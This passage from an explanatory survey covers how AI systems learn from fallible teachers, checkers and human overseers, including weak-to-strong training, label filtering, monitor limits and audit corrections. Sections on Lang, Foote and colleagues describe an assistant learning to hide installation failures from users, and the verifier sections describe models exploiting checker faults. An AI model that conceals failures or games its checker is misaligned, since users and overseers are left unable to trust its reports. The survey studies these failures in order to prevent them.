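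The confidence loss relies on the student usually being right when it disagrees with the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) report a clear failure on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Their teacher, GPT-2, was 64.9% accurate. Qwen-14B, a much larger model, reached 65.9% when trained on GPT-2's labels, 62.2% when the confidence loss was added, and 89.9% when trained on true labels.

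Later work used the idea more cautiously. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) kept α at 0.2 because the extra term was unstable in small batches, and found slight gains. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) approximated the loss by giving the student each question twice, once with the teacher's answer and once with its own. This improved accuracy, but the student learned less of the style the teacher was supposed to pass on.

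### When students correct their teachers

In the simplest theoretical result, a student does better than its teacher because it can't reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) restates this result for linear models and squared error, following Charikar and colleagues (2024). The teacher's error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. With plenty of labels, the student copies the first part and drops the second, so a student flexible enough to fit every mistake would not improve on its teacher. If the student can represent the truth, and the teacher's squared error is 5, of which the student can represent only 1, then the student's error is 1. The improvement of 4 equals the squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's.

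Large neural networks can fit almost any set of labels, so something else must explain their success. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds an explanation in the data. Suppose that a dog's face is easy to recognise and its tail is hard, and that the teacher can use only faces. It labels a picture correctly if the face is visible and guesses if only the tail is. When a picture shows both, the teacher labels it correctly because of the face, and the student learns from such labels that tails also indicate dogs. The student can then recognise dogs from their tails alone, which the teacher cannot do.

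In one simulation, 40% of examples had only easy features, 30% had both easy and hard features, and 30% had only hard ones. The teacher guessed on the examples with only hard features, so about 15% of all its labels were wrong. Among all examples with a hard feature, right labels still outnumbered wrong ones by three to one.

Whether the student benefits depends on the amount of data. When examples are scarce, the student fits many labels by memorising irrelevant details, or noise, in individual examples. Oh and colleagues prove that the outcome then depends on

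n × p² × s⁴ / (σ⁴ × d)

where n is the number of examples, p is the share with both kinds of feature, s is the strength of the hard features, σ is the strength of the noise, and d is the number of dimensions in which the noise varies. If this quantity is large enough, the student shows benign overfitting: it fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and still beats the teacher on new examples. If it is too small, overfitting is harmful, and the student keeps making errors on examples with only hard features.

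| Training examples | Value of the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Fitted every label and did about as well as the teacher |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Fitted every label and beat the teacher |
| 20,000 | 135 | Became nearly perfect early on, then declined with further training |

The last row falls under a different theorem. With abundant data, the student learns both kinds of feature before it memorises noise. At a suitable stopping point, it agrees with all the teacher's correct labels and disagrees with all the wrong ones. Oh and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that if training continues, the correct labels stop influencing the student once it fits them well, and the wrong ones dominate the remaining updates. In their simulation, the student fell back to roughly the teacher's accuracy.

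The pattern was similar but weaker with handwritten digits, some of which had been made almost invisible. The student scored 1.4 points below its teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points above it with 1,000, and only 0.7 points above it with 2,500. Results varied by up to 4 points between runs, so the trend is only suggestive. If it holds, collecting more labels from a weak teacher makes it more important to stop training early. The student's agreement with the teacher's labels is a poor guide to when to stop, because it keeps rising as the student gets worse.

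### Biases that refinement leaves in place

A student can also rewrite its teacher's labels before training on them, which researchers call label refinement. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, ask whether label refinement would produce the right answers if data were unlimited. In their model, the student can already answer in several ways, such as in different personas, but uses the right one too rarely. The teacher favours the right persona but carries it out imperfectly.

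Training a student on a blend of its own answers and its teacher's provably leaves an error that more data can't remove. If the student's answers are 2 points too high and the teacher's are 1 point too high, every weighted average of them is between 1 and 2 points too high. If the biases had opposite signs, some blend would cancel them, but the student couldn't know which blend.

Refinement leaves a bias for another reason. The student sees some of the teacher's answers, infers from them which persona to adopt, and writes new labels accordingly. Suppose the student starts with a 10% probability on the right persona, and the teacher's answers are nine times as likely under that persona as under the alternative. The probability rises to 50%, so half of the new labels still come from the wrong persona. Stronger evidence would reduce that share, but the share reaches zero only if the teacher's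 answers are impossible under the wrong persona.

Somerstep and colleagues propose using the teacher's labels only to identify the right persona, and taking the answers from the student. To test this, they grouped GPT-4o-mini's answers into clusters and trained the model on the cluster closest to the teacher's answers. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. Training on the teacher's answers reduced accuracy, and refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully teach the persona. The researchers call their procedure idealised and doubt that it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The procedure also assumes that the student's answers are correct once it uses the right persona. If student and teacher share a false belief, all three methods will preserve it.

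### Trust Functions

A single α applies the same degree of trust to every label, even though a weak teacher may be reliable on some questions and unreliable on others. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) estimate the probability that each label is right. Using questions with known answers, they train a small network to predict whether the teacher's answer is correct from the activity in the teacher's last layer at the answer's final token. The network then scores the teacher's labels on new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring labels. In effect, these labels get a likelihood exponent of 1 and the rest get 0.

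In the main test, the network learned from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and then filtered labels for five other multiple-choice question sets. The teacher, OLMo2-1B, answered only 43.1% of test questions correctly, but on average 93% of the labels the network kept were correct. The table shows the results for OLMo2-13B, a student with 13 billion parameters. Every trained version used the same number of labels.

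| Training labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Teacher's labels, unfiltered | 74.7% |
| Those in which the teacher was most confident | 75.1% |
| Those on which two teachers agreed | 76.7% |
| Those that a public reward model scored highest | 78.4% |
| Those that the trust function scored highest | 80.9% |
| True labels | 81.2% |

The remaining gap of 0.3 points is small but statistically significant (p = 0.026). Of eight students from two model families, two did significantly worse with filtered labels than with true ones, one did significantly better, and five did about as well.

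These figures also show a weakness of the PGR. OLMo2-13B would have a PGR of 81% before any training, because it starts so far above its teacher. Training on unfiltered labels adds only 0.9 points of accuracy, but the resulting PGR of 83% would look like a success. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the untrained student's accuracy, which gives 12% for unfiltered labels and 96% for filtered ones.

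Filtering labels by the teacher's stated confidence worked much less well than filtering them by its internal state. Burns and colleagues had also tried keeping only the labels in which the teacher was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

Filtering can improve training through the examples it selects as well as the errors it removes. On chess puzzles, the student Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% after training on filtered labels and 39.9% after training on correct moves for randomly chosen puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles but substituted the official moves, it solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter selected. The filter tended to select easy puzzles, but training on a random selection of equal difficulty gave only 35.9%, so easiness alone can't explain the result.

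Even random rewards can raise Qwen models' mathematics scores, so gains in those scores need careful interpretation. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore also trained a Llama model on a small Gemma model's answers to mathematics problems. The Llama model scored 45.8% before training, 43.0% after training on unfiltered answers, 51.1% after training on filtered answers, and 51.7% after training on true labels.

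The method still needs true labels from a related task, and it depends on the format of that task. A filter network trained on MMLU scored a randomly chosen right label above a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time on other multiple-choice questions, but one trained on chess puzzles did so only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Even within one format, filtered labels can produce worse results than true ones. In chess, OLMo2-13B reached 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with true ones. The researchers also used true labels to decide how many of the teacher's labels to keep, although they describe a way to set the cut-off from a small audited sample.

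### Using labels only where the student needs them

Lang and colleagues filter the teacher's labels by whether the student already knows the answer. They train the student to predict this, using questions with true labels from another dataset. If the student predicts at least an 80% chance that it is right, it trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

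With GPT-2 as the teacher, this raised accuracy on BoolQ to 68.6%, compared with 62.2% for the confidence loss. The margin was smaller on science questions (83.3% against 82.2%) and on a test of everyday reasoning (75.1% against 73.4%). Both methods allow the student's answers to override its teacher's, but Lang and colleagues checked the student's confidence against true answers, at least on another task.

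That check doesn't always transfer to new kinds of task. After training on school science questions, the student's self-assessment ranked a question it could answer above one it couldn't 89% of the time on another science set, 79% on BoolQ, and 48% on mathematics word problems, slightly below chance. If the student is confidently wrong on a new kind of task, it will train on its own mistake, as in the second row of the confidence-loss example. A trust function may make the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong label on a question the student would have answered correctly.

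### Teachers on unfamiliar ground

Teachers often have to label material unlike anything they learned from, as when a radiologist reads scans from an unfamiliar machine and may misread them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label distorted ones. They tested 19 kinds of distortion, of the sort a bad camera might produce. For 11 of them, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than its teacher.

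RAVEN uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. This risks favouring whichever teacher already agrees with the student, because that is the easiest way to reduce the loss. RAVEN therefore begins with equal weights and uses only examples on which all the teachers agree. After this start, the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, without seeing any true labels.

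On three collections of images from unfamiliar sources, RAVEN with three teachers recovered 16% of the gap on average, compared with 10% for equal weights and 2% for a single teacher. It did much better on some text tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, it reached 70.2% on reviews by unfamiliar customers, close to the 70.8% achieved with true labels. The teachers in these tests mostly differed only in their random starting points, so their agreement does little to rule out a shared mistake. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that such teachers may not capture the variety of human experts.

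### A teacher's accuracy and its value

Li and Cai show that the most accurate teacher is not always the best choice. A teacher with large errors of a kind the student drops may be better than one with small errors that the student copies. In one of their examples, two teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but one produces a student with an error of 3 and the other a student with an error of 6.

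You can't tell from the teachers' labels alone whether a student will be more accurate than its teacher. Li and Cai describe two possible worlds with identical questions and labels but different true answers, which no amount of unlabelled data could distinguish. In the first, a teacher has a squared error of 3.25 and its student does worse, at 4.25. In the second, the teacher's error is 11.25 and the student does better, at 8.25. The best weighting of this teacher against a second one also changes, from 5:3 in the first world to 3:5 in the second.

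The proofs cover squared error and linear students, so they don't apply to fine-tuning a whole language model, which is not linear. Within those limits, a few true labels can be enough to choose among the teachers, because with m teachers the learner has at most m − 1 unknown quantities to estimate, however large the student is. The learner can train one student on each teacher's labels and use the true labels to compare the students, since the most accurate teacher may not produce the best student.

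## Finding out how reliable the overseer is

When a learner tries to work out an overseer's reliability from the overseer's signals alone, there are worlds it cannot tell apart, like Li and Cai's pair. Methods such as SafeBayes have the same limitation. To distinguish these worlds, the learner needs an assumption about the overseer or facts from another source.

### Reliability and the scale of the reward

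Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a choice depends only on the product of β, which measures how careful the person is, and the gap in reward between the options. Suppose a person picks A over B 70% of the time and A over C 90% of the time. The products are 0.85 and 2.2, so the gap between A and C is 2.6 times the gap between A and B. Further choices will not reveal the size of either gap or the value of β.

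*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates what a learner can infer from unlimited comparisons. If the learner knows β and the person sees everything that happens, the learner can work out the value of every course of action from the person's choices, except for a constant added equally to all the values. If the learner doesn't know β, it can't determine the scale of the values either.

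A learner can still compare the β of two people who want the same thing. If a second person picks A over B 90% of the time, that person's β is 2.6 times the first person's. To get an absolute figure, the learner needs to know the size of one gap in reward. If A is the same as B plus a pound in cash, the first person's β is 0.85 per pound. Ghosal and colleagues applied the same principle when they calibrated on known rewards.

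All of this assumes that β is positive. A person with a negative β tends to pick the worse option. If the learner reverses the sign of β and of every reward, it predicts the same choices.

### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner sees only the behaviour. Even if it has seen enough to predict every action perfectly, any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces exactly that behaviour. For example, a man who eats cake every day may like cake and plan well, or he may hate cake and plan very badly.

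Watching the overseer in other situations may not help, because the planner can account for his behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the learner does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the overseer's behaviour.

Scientists usually handle such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Since the planner and the reward together generate the behaviour, their program can't be much shorter than one that describes the behaviour alone. Some absurd explanations come close to that limit:

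- The person values nothing and would do the same things whatever the rewards were.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always picks the best action.
- The person values avoiding exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

A sensible explanation, with real preferences and typical human biases, needs a longer program than the absurd ones. Reversing both its planner and its reward produces an opposite explanation of nearly equal length. So a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations and can't distinguish the sensible one from its opposite. The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely.

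They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which it can't derive from observation. The ten-verdict example assumed that the overseer is right more often than not. Without that assumption, the verdicts would fit equally well with a person who prefers B and errs 70% of the time. People make such assumptions about one another, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. Preferences can therefore still be inferred, but a designer has to supply some of the assumptions.

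### What a checker's own record leaves open

An automatic checker's mistakes can be just as hard to find, even though it has no preferences to infer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a monitor that has access to every question, answer and verdict from training, along with the model's weights and anything that can be computed from them. They assume that the checker accepts every right answer, so its only possible mistakes are wrong answers that it accepts ("accepted errors").

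Suppose the checker accepts two kinds of answer, X and Y. The verdicts are compatible with several possible truths, including these:

| | Answers of kind X | Answers of kind Y |
|---|---|---|
| Truth 1 | Right | Right |
| Truth 2 | Right | Wrong |
| Truth 3 | Wrong | Right |

Training uses only the verdicts. If it starts from the same model and uses the same random choices under all three truths, then the first answer, its verdict and the resulting change to the model are also the same. Every later step is identical for the same reason, so the three truths produce the same record however long training lasts.

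A monitor therefore can't detect whether accepted errors exist, because it will raise the alarm exactly as often under Truth 1, where there are none, as under Truth 2. It also can't identify which accepted answers are wrong, even if it is told that some are. Any verdict it gives on a particular answer is correct under one of Truths 2 and 3 and wrong under the other, so its chance of error is at least one half under one of them.

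The third limit applies to corrections to training that are meant to reduce accepted errors without identifying them. Under Truth 2, a safe correction makes Y rarer without making X rarer, and under Truth 3 it does the reverse. The record is the same in both cases, so the correction is too, and no correction can do both. A KL penalty has this limitation because it depends only on the current and starting models. It restricts how far the share of errors can move, but if training has made right answers more common than they were at the start, the penalty pulls their share back down.

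Training can make the errors that a checker accepts more common. Moya and colleagues give a simple model with one question and three answers: a right one that passes, a wrong one that passes, and one that fails. The checker rewards the two passing answers equally, but training strengthens whichever the model writes more often. If the model starts by giving the wrong one 30% of the time and the right one 20%, the ratio of wrong to right keeps rising. In a larger simulation, the acceptance rate rose in all three cases tested, but accuracy depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. Accuracy improved when that share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

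These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every truth compatible with the verdicts, but they don't imply that every monitor fails on every task. Anyone who understands the task can exclude many of the possible truths. For example, a person can see that the word "python" has no bearing on a sum. But that person is in effect another overseer, and may also be wrong.

### Agreement between overseers

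The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method for learning from several fallible overseers in 1979. It doesn't need any true answers:

1. Guess the right answer to each question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each overseer's error rates by comparing their verdicts with the guesses.
3. Work out the probable answers again, giving more weight to overseers with lower error rates.
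4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

A small case shows why agreement carries information. Suppose that overseers answer yes-or-no questions, err independently, and are equally accurate whichever answer is right. If two of them have accuracies p₁ and p₂, and agree on a fraction a of the questions, then

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Adding a third overseer turns one equation with two unknowns into three equations with three unknowns. If the first and second overseers agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so p₁ is 0.9. The second and third overseers' accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

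The negative square root of 0.64 gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which is the reversed twin again. To exclude it, the learner must assume that the overseers do better than chance.

The method fails badly when overseers share their errors. Suppose two overseers are each 70% accurate but always give the same verdict, perhaps because they learned from the same source, while a third is independent and 90% accurate. The first two agree 100% of the time, and each agrees with the third 66% of the time. The same equations then give an accuracy of 100% for the first two and 66% for the third. The learner would therefore side with the first two whenever they disagreed with the third.

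Language models used as judges share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. The earlier formula for correlated verdicts puts their correlation at about 0.44. One method that accounts for such correlation beat majority voting on most benchmarks. In a separate study, combining judges closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study used the combined verdicts to train a model.

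### Choosing which teacher to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) finds that a learner that knows how reliable its teachers are can often learn more by asking a less rational one, because that teacher's mistakes reveal how close two options are in value.

Suppose the learner already knows that A is better than B and wants to know whether the gap is 1 or 3. A teacher with β = 10 will pick A almost every time in both cases, so its answer gives almost no information. A teacher with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. If both gaps are equally likely, one comparison gives only about 0.07 bits of information, but a hundred comparisons would usually be enough to tell which gap is right. When the learner doesn't yet know which option is better, it should ask the more rational teacher.

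Barnett and colleagues tested this with simulated restaurant recommendations. The learner had to find out how much cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options mattered, and could ask any of 21 teachers with β between 0 and 4. For each question, it chose the teacher it calculated would improve its estimate most. Over 100 questions, this worked better than always asking the most rational teacher or picking teachers at random. On average, the learner started with more rational teachers to find out which restaurants were better, then moved to less rational ones to find out by how much.

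The learner in this experiment could learn from teachers' mistakes because it knew every teacher's β in advance. Without β, a mistake could mean either that the options were close in value or that the teacher was careless. The simulated teachers also made no systematic errors. A teacher who consistently preferred expensive restaurants by mistake would have taught the learner that higher prices made restaurants better.

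### Modelling what the overseer can see

An overseer with good judgement can still give misleading signals if they can't see everything the learner does. Lang, Foote and colleagues model a person who sees some of what an AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses based on the value they expect given that belief. Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages.

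Suppose a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one −5. If a user who sees a clean log believes there is an 80% chance the installation worked, a clean log is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 to that user.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value as the user judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails and shows the error | −5 | −5 |
| Fails and hides the error | −5 | 7 |
| Succeeds with a short log | 10 | 7 |
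| Succeeds with a long log that proves it, at a cost of 1 | 9 | 9 |

An assistant trained on this user's choices learns to hide its failures, which Lang, Foote and colleagues call deceptive inflation. It also learns to print the long log, although the short one is better. They call this overjustification, meaning that the AI accepts a worse result to make a good impression. They prove that if ordinary preference training produces a policy worse than the best one, the policy shows at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what happens fully determines what the person sees.

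Changing β doesn't help, because the user ranks the four logs in the same order at every positive β. The mistake is in the 80% figure. If the user knew exactly how often the assistant hides its failures, and reasoned perfectly, the feedback would be right on average. But training changes how often the assistant hides them, so a belief that was accurate at the start can become too generous.

A learner that knows the user's belief can correct for it. The user rates a clean log 12 points above a visible error, and believes that a clean log means an 80% chance of success and a visible error means none. So success is worth 12/0.8 = 15 points more to the user than failure. The learner can give 15 points for success and none for hiding errors. If it wrongly thought the user's belief was 60%, it would calculate 12/0.6 = 20 points instead.

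If the assistant never shows an error, the learner has nothing to compare a clean log with, so it cannot learn from any amount of feedback how much the user cares about success. Lang, Foote and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the part of the reward that feedback leaves undetermined. They show that the ambiguity sometimes disappears and is sometimes large enough to allow any amount of regret.

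Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs using features, such as whether a proof is correct or a robot has grasped a ball. In one early experiment, people who watched a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner with an accurate model of their beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping and try to grasp the ball.

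In this model, the value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person likes it. Suppose a reader cares whether a proof is correct and whether it is tidy, but believes that every tidy proof is correct and every untidy one is wrong. The learner can infer only the total value of the two features from her feedback. If she also judges an easy proof that she can see is correct though untidy, the learner can work out the value of each feature. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the combinations of features the person believes she has seen span all those that can occur.

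Their learner can use a broader model of the person's beliefs than the true one, as long as the broader model can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large language model. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper has no experiments. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to the proposal, since the model of the person's beliefs has to come from somewhere other than the person's choices.

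### Correcting for known error rates

The errors of an automatic checker can be simpler than this. If they are random and the learner knows their rates, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, offer two ways to correct for them. The backward correction changes the reward. Let f again be the false-positive rate and m the false-negative rate. The learner replaces the checker's reward of 1 or 0 with

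(reward − f) / (1 − f − m)

For the earlier checker with f = 0.2 and m = 0.3, a pass is now worth 1.6 and a fail −0.4. A right answer passes 70% of the time, so it earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average. A wrong answer earns 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect checker would give. However, the correction adds noise, especially when the checker is poor. With f = 0.4 and m = 0.5, a pass is worth 6 and a fail −4.

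The forward correction changes the updates and needs only the false-negative rate, m. It gives each accepted answer a weight of m and each rejected one a weight of m − 1. With m = 0.3, right answers get 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 on average, and wrong answers get 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.5. Training therefore makes wrong answers rarer and does not push right answers up or down on average. A higher false-positive rate would weaken the push against wrong answers but not reverse it, provided that J stayed positive.

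The learner has to apply the backward correction after GRPO's group normalisation. If it applied the correction first, the normalisation would cancel it, because subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another leaves the advantages unchanged. Rad and colleagues' J result shows that the average update already points the right way while J is positive, so the correction mainly restores the update's size.

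The gains with real checkers are modest. Gupta and Joshi report that the corrections by Cai and colleagues added 1.2 to 2.8 points to the score with a rule checker alone. The learner can estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. When the checker rejected right answers because of their format, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both the false-positive and false-negative rates beforehand from a small set of answers known to be right or wrong. It gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with reward models as checkers.

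Both approaches assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes, even when the correction used the true error rates, and that only rechecking the labels solved the problem. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier evidence of robustness to noise came from contaminated datasets.

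In the worked example, suppose the answer key for one question contains the wrong answer that the model tends to give. The checker then always accepts that mistake and rejects the right answer. The backward correction uses the average error rates across all questions, so it scores the mistake 1.6 and the right answer −0.4, which increases the mistake's advantage.

Error rates can also change as the model learns to trigger the checker's mistakes. If the false-positive rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the correction still assumes 0.2, a wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.8, nearly as much as a right one. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that the model could exploit.

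### Audits

An audit checks whether a verdict is correct, using a source that the learner has reason to trust more than the overseer. In the example with X and Y, one audit that finds a Y answer wrong rules out Truths 1 and 3. Randomly chosen audits also measure the overseer's reliability, and about 320 are enough to estimate an accuracy of 0.7 to within five percentage points.

Moya and colleagues use audits to correct training as it happens. Their projected audit correction adds three steps to each update:

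1. From the accepted answers that audits have shown to be wrong, work out which change to the model's weights would make such answers rarer.
2. Remove the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate.
3. Multiply what remains by a chosen strength and add it to the ordinary update.

Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, and the correction doesn't change the acceptance rate, so any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to right answers. Suppose an ordinary update would make right answers 6 points more common and accepted errors 3 points more common. If the correction shifts 4 points from accepted errors to right answers, right answers become 10 points more common and accepted errors 1 point less common. The acceptance rate rises by 9 points with or without the correction.

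The correction must outweigh the pressure from the checker's rewards, so here it must shift more than 3 points. The theorem also requires audits to cover every accepted error the model makes, though auditing fewer can be enough if suppressing the audited errors also suppresses the rest. The method fails if errors become rarer only when the acceptance rate falls, because the second step then removes the whole correction. If the checker also rejects right answers, a fall in accepted errors no longer guarantees higher accuracy.

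The method was tested on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each question came with a hint that had the last two digits right but a mistake in the others, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the model had trained on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and answers that failed.

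| Training method | Right answers on test questions |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| With audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

GRPO alone passed the checker 99.4% of the time. The result from auditing a quarter of the accepted answers is more useful, because a learner that can audit all of them could train on the audits instead. Partial auditing works because the answers are selected at random. If each accepted answer has a one in four chance of being audited and each error found counts four times, the estimated correction is right on average, though noisier. The audits in this experiment were always correct, and the only shortcut was one the researchers had planted.

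When a checker has a serious fault, occasionally using a perfect one may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who alternated between a faulty checker and a perfect one during training. When they used the perfect checker every ten steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

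True labels can be more useful when researchers choose carefully what to audit. In a study of models trained on their own majority vote, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Another study audited the tests used to grade code. Sixteen sample programs per task were enough to predict where gaps in the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem.

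### Errors that fade over time

A learner can sometimes do without audits if it knows how fast the overseer improves. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study people who get better at judging what they like, as someone might after a few weeks with a new music service. In each round, the learner offers two options and the person picks one. The choice depends on the difference in value between the options, plus an error. The error can take any form and can depend on everything that has happened so far, but in round t its size is at most a constant times

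t^(ρ − 1)

where ρ is between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.5, the largest possible error in round 10,000 is 1% of what it was in the first round. At ρ = 0.75 it is 10%, and at ρ = 1 it never shrinks.

Cheng and colleagues prove that for some people, any learner's total regret after T rounds grows at least as fast as the larger of √T and T^ρ, even if the learner knows ρ. The proof again compares different possible sets of preferences, with errors that cancel the difference between two of them so that the feedback looks the same under both. Because the errors are limited in size, they can hide only a small difference, which limits the regret they cause.

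The algorithm RoSMID has regret that grows no faster than this, apart from a logarithmic factor. It takes smaller steps when ρ is larger, so it gives each choice less weight when the person's errors last longer. For ρ above 0.5, its average regret per round shrinks about as fast as the errors do. If ρ is below 1, the learner therefore eventually does nearly as well as if it had known the person's preferences from the start. In simulations with 100,000 rounds, regret grew somewhat more slowly than the theoretical bound.

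The guarantee requires the options to vary continuously and the person's utility to have a single, well-rounded peak. If the learner doesn't know ρ, it must choose in advance how much error to tolerate. One setting of RoSMID works for any ρ below 0.75. A more cautious setting works for any ρ below 0.9, but on some problems its regret grows at least as fast as T^0.8 even when the person makes no errors. Over 10,000 rounds, T^0.8 is about sixteen times √T.

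A permanent preference for longer answers corresponds to ρ = 1, where the guarantee is vacuous. A person's choices alone won't show whether their errors are fading, because choices can become more consistent either when the person corrects a mistake or when the mistake becomes a habit.
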